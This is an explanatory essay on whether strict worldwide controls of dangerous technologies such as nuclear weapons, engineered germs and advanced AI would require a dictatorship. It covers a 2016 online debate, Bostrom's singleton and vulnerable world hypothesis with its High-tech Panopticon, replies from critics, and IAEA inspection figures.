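# Strict worldwide technology controls, democratic government and the risk of a benevolent-looking dictatorship

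## The dispute and its terms

Strict worldwide control of a technology is a ban or licensing rule meant to bind every state and person, enforced by inspection and force. People began proposing such controls for nuclear weapons in the 1940s, and later for engineered diseases and advanced AI. Supporters argue that if one uncontrolled use anywhere would be a disaster, a control must hold everywhere, because one with gaps would do little good. Critics answer that anyone able to enforce a control everywhere would be a dictator, however kind they looked.

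The dispute continues. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to ban superintelligence (AI that far outdoes people at nearly everything) now, before another warning shot. A year earlier, the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and of the surveillance company Palantir, lectured on the opposite danger. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he warned of a one-world state whose leader wants to stop all science and wins power by promising "peace and safety". Thiel identified this leader with the Antichrist, but the worry does not depend on his theology.

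### An exchange from 2016

Most of the dispute already appears in a 2016 online argument among readers of *Handling destructive technology*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2016). The essay responds to a complaint about work on the AI control problem, the problem of getting powerful AI systems to do what their makers want. The complaint is that solving this problem only delays the inevitable, because some other technology will eventually be so destructive that humanity has to coordinate to keep everyone from using it. On this view, if humanity learns to coordinate that well before AI arrives, the control problem hardly matters, and if it never learns, solving the control problem will not save it. Christiano agreed that coordination is needed but still thought the technical work was very valuable.

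One participant in the discussion put this into a crude model. Let P1 be the probability that humanity coordinates before the arrival of AI that would be catastrophic without a solution to the control problem. Let P2 be the probability that it coordinates before the next destructive technology after that. If no such technology follows, solving AI control is worth 1 − P1. If one does, the solution is worth only P2 − P1, because in the remaining cases the later technology does the damage instead. For example, if P1 is 0.2 and P2 is 0.6, the value drops from 0.8 to 0.4. The participant guessed that the value would drop by half at most, which implies that a world that had failed to coordinate before AI would have at least an even chance of doing so afterwards. Someone else thought that chance was much too high. On either view, making one technology safe does not remove the need for worldwide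 control in this model.

One reader thought the coordination would be basically impossible without AI doing very intrusive work everywhere. Another replied with a thought experiment about a world like ours in which a single agency, a "singleton-lite", has exclusive access to all technology from after 1950. The agency holds all the powerful computers, so nobody else can run a dangerous AI. It controls semiconductor manufacturing, so nobody else can build such computers, and it also controls advanced manufacturing and chemical synthesis, so nobody can set up a rival chip factory. It mostly defends factories and data centres, and it uses force against criminals who try to build a parallel industry. Such an industry takes hundreds of people working together, and police forces already watch for criminal groups of that size, so the surveillance might not have to be especially invasive. The second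 reader thought it would be much worse to let everyone keep a powerful computer and have the authority watch what they do with it.

Readers disliked the thought experiment. One called it a nightmare and preferred destruction by AI. Another cited the early Soviet Union and revolutionary China, and predicted that medicine and the economy would stagnate. The proposer asked how the arrangement differed, in terms of liberty, from state control of nuclear weapons, which did not seem to infringe anyone's basic liberties very much. Critics replied that nuclear controls had failed to stop North Korea, and that "everything after 1950" covers far more than weapons, including the internet, modern farming and nearly all of medicine. The proposer conceded that nuclear controls had stopped most but not all would-be owners, and explained that the date was only an example. An agency founded in 1935 to hold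 the technology of the 1950s stood for one founded in the future to hold technology that nobody has yet, perhaps whatever comes after 2040.

That clarification answers the fear that people would lose the medicine they have, though future medicine might still require the agency's permission. The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks because nine states hold nuclear weapons, none of them can dictate to all the others, and voters can dismiss some of their governments. State control of the bomb is good evidence that people can live freely without private access to a technology, but it provides no evidence about whether they could do so if a single owner controlled it.

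One critic suggested calling the agency a "global dictatorship enforcing its monopoly on high technology". The proposer did not see why the agency would be a dictatorship any more than any government is. The proposer was then asked how people could remove the agency from power and dismantle it, as voters can change governments, constitutions and even EU treaties, and what would counterbalance an agency with sole access to high technology. Nobody in the exchange answered either question in detail. The proposer insisted that "dictatorship" and "authoritarian" are words with actual meanings, that a democracy can pass and enforce laws without becoming a dictatorship, and that imagining a world is different from wanting to build it.

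### What the words mean

The proposer was right that the word "democratic" can apply to a world authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines democracy as a method of collective decision-making in which the participants are in some way equal at an essential stage. This definition covers groups of any size, from families to global organizations. It also does not imply approval, so somebody can agree that a body is democratic and still think it should not exist.

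This is too loose for a dispute about dictatorship, since one fair vote to install a ruler for life would count as a democratic decision. The philosopher Karl Popper offered a stricter test in *On the Theory of Democracy*, a 1987 essay for Der Spiegel. He argued that there are only two forms of state, those in which people can get rid of the government without bloodshed and those in which they cannot. Governments rule everywhere, not the people, so he thought the old question of who should rule (the best, the workers, the majority) was the wrong one. In his view, it does not matter who rules so long as the ruled can remove them. Rulers have a strong incentive to keep people content if they can lose office, but not if they know they are safe.

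Popper's test is incomplete. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without Democrats* raises the case in which people who believe in democracy are removed from power without bloodshed, and their successors may then prevent any further bloodless removal. The governed must therefore be able to change their government peacefully more than once, which requires ways to organize against the present government and rights that it cannot cancel when it starts to lose.

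The terms therefore need fuller definitions. A democratic government is one that the governed can remove, whose decisions they can contest openly, and under which they can rely on protected rights. An authoritarian government is one that its subjects cannot remove by lawful means and that limits open opposition. A totalitarian government is an authoritarian one that also tries to control private life, belief and association. The comparisons with the Soviet Union and Maoist China are to totalitarian government, and the singleton-lite, as its proposer described it, does not obviously fit that definition. An agency that guards chip factories has no evident reason to care what people believe, though it might acquire one if guarding factories turned out not to be enough.

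The term "singleton" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton need not be a tyranny. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers gave one another preferential treatment. It can also contain a huge variety of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives can decide its goals.

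In the lectures that Reason covered, Thiel put Bostrom among the people who "argue for world government to stop science". Bostrom's 2005 paper does not support that description. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would form eventually, but held that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and warned that if one goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. Bostrom's later "vulnerable world hypothesis" gives Thiel's description more support. It holds that some level of technology will very probably devastate civilization unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

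By definition, however, a singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence, so it can presumably prevent its voters from abolishing it. A democratic singleton might let people change who runs it and what it does while the order itself remains permanent. The critic in 2016 had asked about both removing the agency and dismantling it, and a world authority could allow removal without allowing dismantling.

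Under these definitions, an elected government that bans a weapon remains democratic as long as people can campaign against the ban, rely on the courts and vote out the politicians who passed it. This is true even if the ban is harsh and the police search houses to enforce it. Much of the angry argument in 2016 came from confusing the harshness of a law with the loss of the power to repeal it. The government would no longer count as democratic if it also made it a crime to argue against the ban, for example on the ground that the arguments spread dangerous knowledge.

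A central bank is a harder case, because nobody elects it and its decisions can put people out of work. In his Der Spiegel essay, Popper complained about officials whom the public can hold to account only with difficulty, if at all. He counted Britain, Denmark and Norway as very good examples of democracies but hesitated over Sweden, because he thought it had an unaccountable fiscal bureaucracy with dictatorial powers. Most central banks in democracies pass the test indirectly, since elected politicians choose the governors and a legislature can rewrite the bank's mandate or abolish the bank. The European Central Bank passes less clearly, because its mandate is set by a treaty that the member states can change only by common agreement. An unelected technology regulator could also be democratic indirectly, provided that somebody whom voters can dismiss has authority over it, but it is hard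 to say who that would be for a worldwide regulator.

Popularity is not part of any of the definitions, so a ruler who has abolished elections is not democratic even with the sincere support of nine people in ten. Having a monarch does not usually make a country undemocratic. Danes cannot vote out their king, but they can vote out the people who govern. A ruler whom nobody can dismiss, but who lets everyone criticize and organize freely, is harder to classify. Popper would call this a dictatorship. By the fuller definition it is neither democratic nor quite authoritarian, and it remains so only as long as the ruler chooses to leave the opposition alone. The case matters because a benevolent-looking world authority would probably look like this at the start.

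### The critics' argument

Neither the critics of 2016 nor Thiel laid the case out step by step. Set in order, it runs as follows.

1. Effective enforcement of a worldwide control must reach into ordinary life.
2. It needs an authority that no state can refuse.
3. The governed could neither remove nor check that authority.
4. Such an authority is a dictatorship.
5. Good intentions do not rescue it, because they are insufficient, temporary or unverifiable.

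The claims about reach, refusal and removal are empirical predictions about what it takes to police a given technology and how states and institutions would behave, and they could be true of one technology and false of another. The fourth premise is mostly a matter of definition, although people care about the definition because "dictatorship" is a word of condemnation. The fifth premise is partly empirical and partly moral. It makes empirical claims about whether good intentions fade and whether outsiders can verify them, and a moral claim about whether good intentions would be enough even if they were real and lasting.

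Rejecting any of the first three premises blocks the inference to dictatorship, because "such an authority" in the fourth means an authority with all three features. The singleton-lite was an objection to the claim about ordinary life. If a technology has a chokepoint, meaning a scarce material, machine or facility without which nobody can build it, the authority can guard the chokepoint and leave people alone. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, gives the claim a mixed verdict in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He finds the monitoring of advanced chips somewhat scary already, and the monitoring needed to be confident that nobody anywhere is secretly improving AI algorithms much scarier. Thiel thinks the reach already exists in finance. Reason reports his examples as tax treaties, financial surveillance and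 sanctions, and Thiel complains that it has become quite difficult to hide one's money. The example is a good one, but it weakens the rest of the argument, because governments that voters can dismiss created much of that apparatus, which shows that intrusive international control can grow without a world dictator.

Critics who cannot show that the controls would reach into ordinary life can try to argue without that claim. An agency with power only over factories would still fail Popper's test if no state could refuse it and no electorate could dismiss it. But it would be a much smaller tyranny than the critics of 2016 had in mind, and anyone calling it a dictatorship over everyone would also have to explain how its power would spread.

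The critics are right that the easier it is for a state to refuse a control, the less strict that control is. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about both national regulation and international restraint, but more hopeful about national regulation because national governments already exist to enforce it, while no equivalent body exists to enforce restraint between states. Carlsmith is not at all sure that anyone should create such a body, with a state's monopoly on violence across the whole world, even if it would greatly lower the risk from AI. Weaker tools include treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors such as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and export controls. A state can refuse all of these, though not without consequences. If they are good enough to control a particular technology, no world ruler is necessary for that technology.

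There is little evidence for or against the claim that the governed could neither remove nor check the authority, because nobody has built the institutions it concerns. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposed a citizens' assembly that could slow AI development. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Carlsmith mentions spreading oversight over several independent bodies, requiring transparency, and writing in sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. An assembly would give people a voice in the decision, but a good answer to the 2016 question about a counterweight has to identify who could resist those carrying the decision out.

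The answer also depends on the kind of control. Under a prohibition nobody may build the technology, and under a monopoly only the authority may. The singleton-lite was a monopoly, and the question about counterweights is most serious for a monopoly, since the agency would hold the machines that make it impossible to resist. National regulators avoid this problem. The US Federal Aviation Administration, as Carlsmith points out, certifies aircraft without building any. Carlsmith expects that keeping the power to permit a technology separate from the power to use it would be much harder between rival states, because there is no neutral third party.

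The premise about good intentions is there because a worldwide authority would hardly present itself as a tyranny. In a conversation for the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, Thiel pointed to a "plot hole" in older stories about the Antichrist, in which people submit to a totalitarian state after some hypnotic speeches and nobody explains why. Thiel suggested that since 1945 people have feared weapons that could end the world, so a ruler can win them over by talking about Armageddon. This mechanism is plausible, but a forecast based on it has to account for some eighty years of that fear without a world state. The most ambitious attempts at limited world government so far, as Bostrom noted, are the League of Nations and the United Nations, which grew out of the two world wars, and both needed the consent of their strongest members.

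Even if all five premises are true, the argument does not show that people should refuse to build the authority. The critic also needs the moral claim that living under such a dictatorship is worse than risking the disaster. The reader who preferred destruction by AI plainly believed this. Someone else could accept every premise, reject the moral claim, and knowingly choose the dictatorship.

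## The case that some technologies need worldwide control

The choice between dictatorship and disaster arises only if some technology is dangerous enough to force it. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in Wired about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom). Building nuclear weapons takes a government's resources, but Joy feared that someone might one day be able to make a self-replicating germ or machine with only a laboratory and some knowledge.

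Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", according to a news report on the website of IATP, an agricultural policy institute. His precedent was the US government's decision to abandon biological weapons, and he thought verification would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics. *A Warning from Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems* (Dixon, 2000) described the idea as voluntary relinquishment. His critics doubted that it could work without a world police force, which Joy was not asking for.

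The inventor Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, shared Joy's fears and often defended his technical predictions against sceptics, but objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that nobody can cancel nanotechnology because it results from countless separate efforts to make things smaller. He also argued that a broad ban would deny treatments to the sick and push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise. He made the same argument to the US Congress in 2003, in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*. He accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also liked a design in which such machines have to fetch their instructions from a secure central server. The server would be a deliberate chokepoint, and whoever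 ran it would have a good deal of power.

Kurzweil's complaint in 2000 was mostly that broad bans would fail. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More argued that they would also lead to tyranny. More put the chance of worldwide agreement at practically zero, because six billion people would not give up technologies with such large medical and military uses. If only some people gave them up, the responsible would be left disarmed against the hateful. He expected coercion to turn a "utopian fantasy" into a "frightening dystopia", with authoritarian control that still failed to stop the technology. The long war on drugs shows that a ban can be both harsh and widely evaded.

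### The urn and the easy bomb

None of the three described in detail what an effective ban would require. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom tried to do so for the worst cases. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

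To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Real bombs needed several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom supposes instead that some glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have warned his colleagues effectively without spreading the secret. If he had persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics, the government could not have explained why, and the students it expelled from the field would have speculated about the reason. Scientists abroad would have discovered the same method anyway. After a few cities were destroyed, governments would have tried to confiscate the glass and the batteries, using paid informers, police raids on homes and perhaps execution on the spot for possession.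 Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

People in democracies can live freely with nuclear physics partly because of a lucky fact about nature. If that fact had been different, the same freedoms might have been too dangerous to allow.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from this. In Bostrom's exact version, continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilization sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features:

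1. Preventive policing is limited. No state can make it virtually impossible for a person or small group on its territory to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose the act.
2. Global governance is limited. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital national security interests are involved.
3. Motives are diverse. Many people and states largely pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

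Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts for more than a decade. Today 15 per cent of the population is over 1.2 billion people. That is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years.

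Bostrom deliberately set the threshold below extinction. He wanted a disaster bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to mass surveillance and world government, and he judged that losing 15 per cent of humanity would be. His definition therefore includes a value judgment. Someone who would rather risk that loss than live in a police state can accept the hypothesis and still reject the remedy.

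### Which dangers call for which powers

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types that need different remedies. In Type-1, which he calls "easy nukes", a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that people who cannot be deterred, the "apocalyptic residual", will probably bring civilization down. Each bomb destroys only one city, so the danger depends on how many people would build one. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, or more than 8,000 people in a world of about eight billion. A technology that is harder to use can also be Type-1 if it is more destructive. If five semi-skilled people could make a germ able to kill billions with a year's work, civilization would probably last only a few years, whereas most cities would probably survive if the same work produced one small nuclear device.

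Making people nicer would not help much. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many destroyers it would take to cause a catastrophe with a given technology. It might take one, or thousands. If the true number is equally likely to fall in any power of ten across a range of three to six powers, halving the number of destroyers moves the world along that range by the logarithm of two, or about 0.3 of a power of ten. That is 10 per cent of a three-power range and 5 per cent of a six-power range.

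The remaining option is preventive policing good enough to catch everyone who starts preparing an attack, and it has to exist everywhere. Bostrom writes that if one release of a germ could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to lack the machinery for continuous surveillance of its citizens, or something equally reliable. He compares a state that refused because it valued privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates. Such a danger therefore calls for both policing and global governance. This supports the critics' first two premises, that the control reaches into ordinary life and that no state may refuse it.

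Protecting against the other types depends much less on watching individuals. In "safe first strike" (Type-2a), a few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction. During the Cold War, each superpower could hide enough missiles, above all in submarines, to retaliate after an attack. Had submarines been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have survived fairly well, and mutual fear could have started a war. Policing citizens doesn't remove this danger and may make it worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing and conscripting people. The remedy is global governance, which for Bostrom could take either form of control distinguished earlier. It could be a prohibition, with every warhead dismantled and inspectors as intrusive as necessary, or a monopoly, with the global institution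 keeping its own arsenal.

Bostrom also places a race to build superintelligent AI in this category when the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone more reckless. As long as only a few organizations can compete in such a race, the targets of control are companies and governments.

In "worse global warming" (Type-2b), many people each do a little damage and the total is devastating. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive to carbon dioxide that the world is heading for 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three. Preventing this again needs global governance, because states would otherwise leave the effort to others, but it rarely needs preventive policing. Dangerous emissions build up slowly, governments can punish polluters afterwards, and it does not matter if a few escape punishment.

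The last type, numbered zero, is an accident. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about six megatons, because they wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. It yielded fifteen. A similar mistake about a physics experiment might destroy the planet. Better policing or governance would not obviously prevent this type of accident, because by definition even perfectly coordinated decision-makers would misjudge the risk and go ahead, and a world authority could do the same.

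So universal surveillance is central to only one of the four types. Like Kurzweil, Bostrom rejects giving up technology broadly. He thinks stopping all invention would be unrealistic, and would sacrifice so much that success would count as an existential catastrophe. He favours restraint in particular areas, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, and wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones. But he thinks restraint alone cannot deal with a danger that persists for a long time and is much easier to create than to defend against.

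### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates what very intensive policing could look like with a scheme he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everybody wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed. The officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide identities until an investigation needs them, and both people and AI systems watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom explains that he chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of all the ways someone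 could use such a system.

Without a system of this sort, frightened governments might resort to the cruder policy of locking up anyone whom unreliable indicators gave more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. Bostrom expects that, after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This is a reasonable guess, and it implies that elections alone would not protect innocent people.

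Bostrom writes that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that would have come to a little under $1.1 trillion. World GDP per person that year was roughly $11,500 at market exchange rates, which puts the cost at about 1.2 per cent of GDP. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for the lower prices in poor countries, GDP per person was around $17,500 and the cost about 0.8 per cent, so Bostrom's claim holds only on this measure. Market rates are the better guide to the cost of cameras and computer chips, which countries buy at world prices, while purchasing power parity is better for the wages of local officers. Growth and inflation have since brought the market-rate share down to about 1 per cent.

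The choice of measure makes little difference to Bostrom's main point, which is that the sum is affordable. He adds that the savings on crime might exceed it. A bigger difficulty is that poor countries would have to spend an above-average share of their output, such as 14 per cent in a country that produces $1,000 per person a year. Rich states would have to pay for the poor ones, and they would probably want to run the systems they paid for. The $140, or 38 cents per person per day, also has to cover the device, the data links, the analysis and the officers.

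### Building it before anyone needs it

Bostrom thinks it is risky to wait until a black ball appears before acting. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and scrapping most of their weapons would have removed most of the danger. But they spent more than ten trillion dollars on nuclear weapons, and decades of negotiation brought only limited disarmament. He concedes that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, went better. But a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, for instance if a blogger explained how anyone could misuse a result that a biology lab had just published. That is too little time to build a worldwide monitoring system, so Bostrom considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused.

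He warns about this himself: "Developing a system for turnkey totalitarianism means incurring a risk". Even if its builders never meant to use the system, someone else could take it over and use it. He suggests technical and institutional safeguards, including "structured transparency", under which the system works only if several independent parties agree. He also argues that a well-meant project begun in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a worse one begun in a panic. That is possible, but it assumes that the safeguards would survive a later panic.

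Bostrom's own reasoning reveals a political difficulty with the timing argument. He expects broad support for extreme measures after spectacular warning shots, and says that without such evidence the will to act may never appear. But the case for building controls early is strongest where there will be no warning shots. Voters would then have to hand over extensive powers with little evidence of the threat, and a government that believed the threat was real would be tempted to go ahead without asking them. The argument from vulnerability does not rule this out. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, it would be theoretically satisfactory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a rescue scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency, and that the capacity to do so need not work by fully legitimate means. He does not recommend this. He is pointing out that the danger is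 a reason to have control but not a reason to make it democratic, which needs a separate argument.

### What Bostrom claims, and what critics thought he claimed

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. If it is true, greatly expanded policing and global governance would protect civilization against most vulnerabilities, and civilization would have no general protection without them. This is a reason to favour both, and its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Bostrom does not judge whether they would be good overall. The drawbacks he lists include despots safe from rebellion, timid conformity, and a world government that never allows anyone to try an alternative. In practice, he suggests starting small, with background checks in some laboratories and closer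 tracking of biotechnology equipment.

Many readers took Bostrom to be saying more. In a long 2022 online essay defending political liberty and fast technological progress, a critic described surveillance as Bostrom's one-size-fits-all antidote and suggested that, on Bostrom's view, even a small credence in the hypothesis requires watching everyone on Earth. Another reader replied that Bostrom does not claim this, and that he calls for universal monitoring only on the assumption that a single malicious act could kill billions. The critic admitted to some loose wording but pointed to the policy summary at the top of the paper, where Bostrom writes that civilization "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to deal with inventions that democratize mass destruction. In a separate discussion, readers complained that the hedges counted for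 little in a paper published in a policy journal, when interviews for the general public had centred on turnkey totalitarianism. One thought a work should be either speculative philosophy or policy advice, with all the caution that advice requires.

The defenders are right about the text. Saying that a general capacity requires surveillance doesn't imply that anyone should want that capacity, and the next item in the same summary describes narrower measures that give partial protection. The complaint about influence is also fair, but it concerns how people may use the argument and doesn't affect whether the argument is correct.

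### Is the world vulnerable?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers. Many people in technology say they can, and this trend makes the hypothesis frightening, but Hanson had yet to see a data series that showed it for any of these technologies. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who held that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons. The index rose steeply until the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar. The heavier weapons also needed large teams, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors could do.

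Kelly's claim is too strong. In 2015 a single airline pilot killed 149 other people by flying into a mountain, though an arsonist in a crowded wooden city might once have killed as many. Sandberg's finding is better evidence, and it counts against the idea that destruction steadily gets easier. It is weaker evidence against the risk of a sudden discovery, since no one could have predicted Hiroshima from a chart of bomb yields drawn in 1938. Its data also end in 2018, so they leave out any effect AI has since had on what amateurs can do.

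Hanson also worried that "bad cases make bad law". Extreme and unlikely scenarios can favour more governance or less, and it is very hard to weigh one set against the other. Bostrom says little about the downsides of governance because he thinks people already know them. Hanson replied that anyone looking for new advantages of governance should also look for new drawbacks. This seems right, since Bostrom imagines future technologies in great detail but hardly considers what future governments might be like.

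In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) takes the hypothesis more seriously. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the view that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if people go on governing themselves as they do now. He thinks most people who work in science and technology assume the friendly version without arguing for it, and he held it himself for most of his life. He adds that nobody can test the vulnerable version in the usual way, because it covers all possible future technologies. Even the invention of a cheap world-destroying device would not show that the disaster had been near-inevitable.

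People can ask how surprising nature has been. Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer who had taught physics and chemistry, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen sketches a planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium under a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, and would think a fire that could consume their world absurd until they had learned enough chemistry to start one. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but even an inexact sketch illustrates how a species could live in a vulnerable world for a long time without suspecting it.

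His most telling example is an estimate by the bomb designer Ted Taylor, who said that a crude nuclear device with a better than even chance of bringing down the World Trade Center would take about a dozen kilograms of plutonium-oxide powder, some high explosive and a few things from a hardware store. The actual world is therefore closer to "easy nukes" than it looks. The main difference is that the plutonium-oxide powder is scarce, and guarding it takes far less surveillance than watching everyone who visits a hardware store.

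The critic of 2022 tried to estimate the danger from the historical record. He guessed that humanity has made between 220 million and a billion inventions and discoveries without a black ball. If the chance of disaster per invention has stayed constant, each batch of 100,000 must have been at least 99.97 to 99.993 per cent safe for humanity to have had at least an even chance of surviving so far. This gives only an upper limit on the risk, which could be zero. But he calculated that if invention keeps accelerating to three billion a year by 2200, even 99.993 per cent safety per batch would give only a 12 per cent chance of getting through that year. The record so far is therefore compatible with either a safe or a disastrous future.

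### Would surveillance be necessary, and would it help?

The same critic made two objections that apply whether or not the hypothesis is true. One is that protective technologies may be enough. Against an engineered germ, people could use cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems instead of surveillance cameras. He imagines an urn holding one black ball and one white ball that neutralizes it. Drawing one at a time gives an even chance of getting the black ball first, whereas drawing both together ensures that the white one comes with it. He therefore favours faster invention by more people, the opposite of Joy's advice.

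Other readers found two weaknesses in this argument. First, a defence must be deployed as well as discovered. An attacker needs to release a germ only once in one place, while defenders may need to get a vaccine to everybody, and faster invention also brings the germ sooner. Second, a Type-1 technology is defined as one that probably devastates civilization under present conditions, so a germ that masks and vaccines would stop does not count as a black ball. The critic replied that this makes surveillance necessary by definition, which is a fair objection, because the definition cannot show that any such technology exists. Each real danger needs its own comparison of the cost and speed of attack and defence, and where the defence wins, there is no case for universal monitoring of that danger.

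He also objects that a surveillance state would have little motive to reduce the risk. Governments could already stop subsidizing fossil fuels and wasteful farming, but most do not, because the people who gain from the subsidies are organized and those who lose are not. A world government could spread the costs over more people. To stay in power, it might crush dissent, hold back inventions that could create rivals, and develop the most dangerous weapons for itself. Oppression might also make more people want to destroy everything.

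Some replied that Bostrom says only that effective governance could solve these problems, not that a powerful government would. That is true, but it leaves his case incomplete, because the value of the system depends on the probability that the hypothesis is true multiplied by how much the system would lower the chance of devastation. The critic accepts the probability for the sake of argument but says that the reduction may be close to zero or even negative.

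He probably exaggerates. Rulers do not suffer from bad farm policy, but a plague could kill them, and a nuclear bomb in the capital would. They have a selfish reason to keep such weapons from everybody else, and so far they seem to have succeeded, since no group other than a state is believed to have ever had a nuclear weapon. But self-interest does not stop them from building the weapons themselves, or from taking risks that fall on other people. So the objection is strongest against a monopoly over a dangerous technology, and against any authority whose leaders could shelter from the consequences.

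Nielsen dislikes the Panopticon and suspects there are other ways out, but he asks whether surveillance has to be as bad as it has been in the past. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, and the big technology companies have done less harm to individuals than he would have predicted in 2000. He proposes research on "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while giving very strong guarantees of liberty and privacy. He is hopeful because designers have hardly tried the obvious improvements. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and no effective competition, and they have seldom divided the work among bodies with different motives. The comparison with Apple is limited, as Nielsen partly acknowledges when he says the company has no power of life and death over him. He can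 also buy a different phone, and Apple answers to courts and legislatures that it does not control.

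## How far enforcement would reach into ordinary life

Nuclear controls are the usual example of a worldwide control that leaves people alone. Bostrom's Panopticon, in which everyone wears a camera around their neck, is an extreme example of an intrusive one. Most real and proposed controls fall somewhere in between, and how intrusive each one is depends on whether the technology has a chokepoint and how many failures the world will tolerate.

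### Nuclear material and chemical plants

Making plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes a large industrial plant, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors materials and plants. States declare what they have, and inspectors check the stocks, seal containers, install cameras and compare buildings with their declared designs. The agency can also carry out special inspections when a state has not given it enough information, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear security.

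The IAEA's nuclear safeguards operation is small. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states in 2025, along with nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals. The IAEA covered just over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024, so that is a little over two verifications per site. Its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so about 38 were at work worldwide on an average day. They can demand entry to a location within 24 hours, and sometimes within two, but World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* records only 183 such visits in 2018.

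These inspectors mostly meet managers and technicians at nuclear sites. Those workers put up with background checks, searches at the gate and limits on what they may publish. Almost everyone else can go through life without noticing the system.

Light inspection also produces limited knowledge. For 2024, the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. In another 92 it could conclude this only for declared material, and for 15 it drew no conclusion. The five official nuclear powers open only selected facilities. The IAEA (2026) reports that field verification in Iran stopped altogether in February. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have all acquired bombs outside the non-proliferation treaty. The world has lived with these gaps because each failure so far has added one more nuclear state and has not ended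 civilization, but the same record would be disastrous for a technology that had to be stopped every time.

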